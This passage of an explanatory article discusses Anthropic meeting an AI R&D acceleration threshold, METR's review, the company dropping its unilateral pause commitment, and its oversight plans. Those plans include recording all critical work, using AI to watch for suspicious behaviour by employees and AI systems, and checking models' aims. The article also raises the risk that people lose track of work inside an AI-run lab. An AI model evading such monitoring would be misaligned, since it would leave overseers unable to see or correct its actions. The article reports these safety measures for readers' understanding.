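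The case for acting on expectations is that measurements come late. Anthropic says that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". Suppose the pace of research doubles today, from 1.25 index points a month to 2.5, and the first models to benefit finish training four months from now. After three months of their scores, the index is only 3.75 points above the old trend, which could be luck if individual models typically miss the trend by 3 points. After six months of scores, it is 7.5 points above, and the change is fairly clear. By then, ten months after the pace doubled, the company has done research that would have taken 20 months at the old pace.

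Acting on a forecast avoids this delay but is harder to check. In the filing, Anthropic does not say which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. Its forecasts are among the material it had METR leave out. Anthropic could deposit the forecasts with METR now and release them once the models are on sale, when the forecasts would be of little use to competitors. Outsiders could then see whether its expectations had been sound.

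A forecast also has to allow for obstacles. METR found no clear shortage of compute, data or new ideas that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view had changed several times and it was not confident. Rodriguez describes what would happen if the speed-up kept growing: two years' worth of progress would take a year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. If each step took half as long as the one before, the total would never exceed 24 months. No real process speeds up without limit, and Cotra's point about ideas getting harder to find is one reason why this one might stop early, though nobody knows how early.

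### What crossing the line now requires

Before February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed the company to hold back or pause a model if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. Version 3 dropped that general promise, and the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic now lists its own plans separately from stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry, and says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

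Its reason is that if a careful developer stops and the others don't, the less careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses the influence and the access to advanced models that it needs for safety research. The objection is that every company can say the same of the others, so nobody stops. Anthropic's limit also doesn't hold when several companies are racing, which is when people most need it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace across the industry on 12 September, while METR was still studying how much Anthropic had sped up. Mowshowitz argues more broadly in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's attempt to lead by example draws others into the race as well, and that the example is still far from good enough.

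The plans for this threshold are mostly about oversight. Anthropic wants to reach a state it calls "eyes on everything", where it records all critical AI development work and uses AI to look for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, regular checks of its models' aims, and internal testing that finds more weaknesses in its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programme do. These measures address a danger described in the company's filing, which is that people may lose track of what happens inside a laboratory where AI does much of the work. They don't slow AI development, so they help with the shortage of time only if AI also speeds up work on safeguards.

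In its 10 November filing, Anthropic said only that it was "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold. On 5 November, McCandlish had promised that the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, along with new steps to strengthen safety and security.
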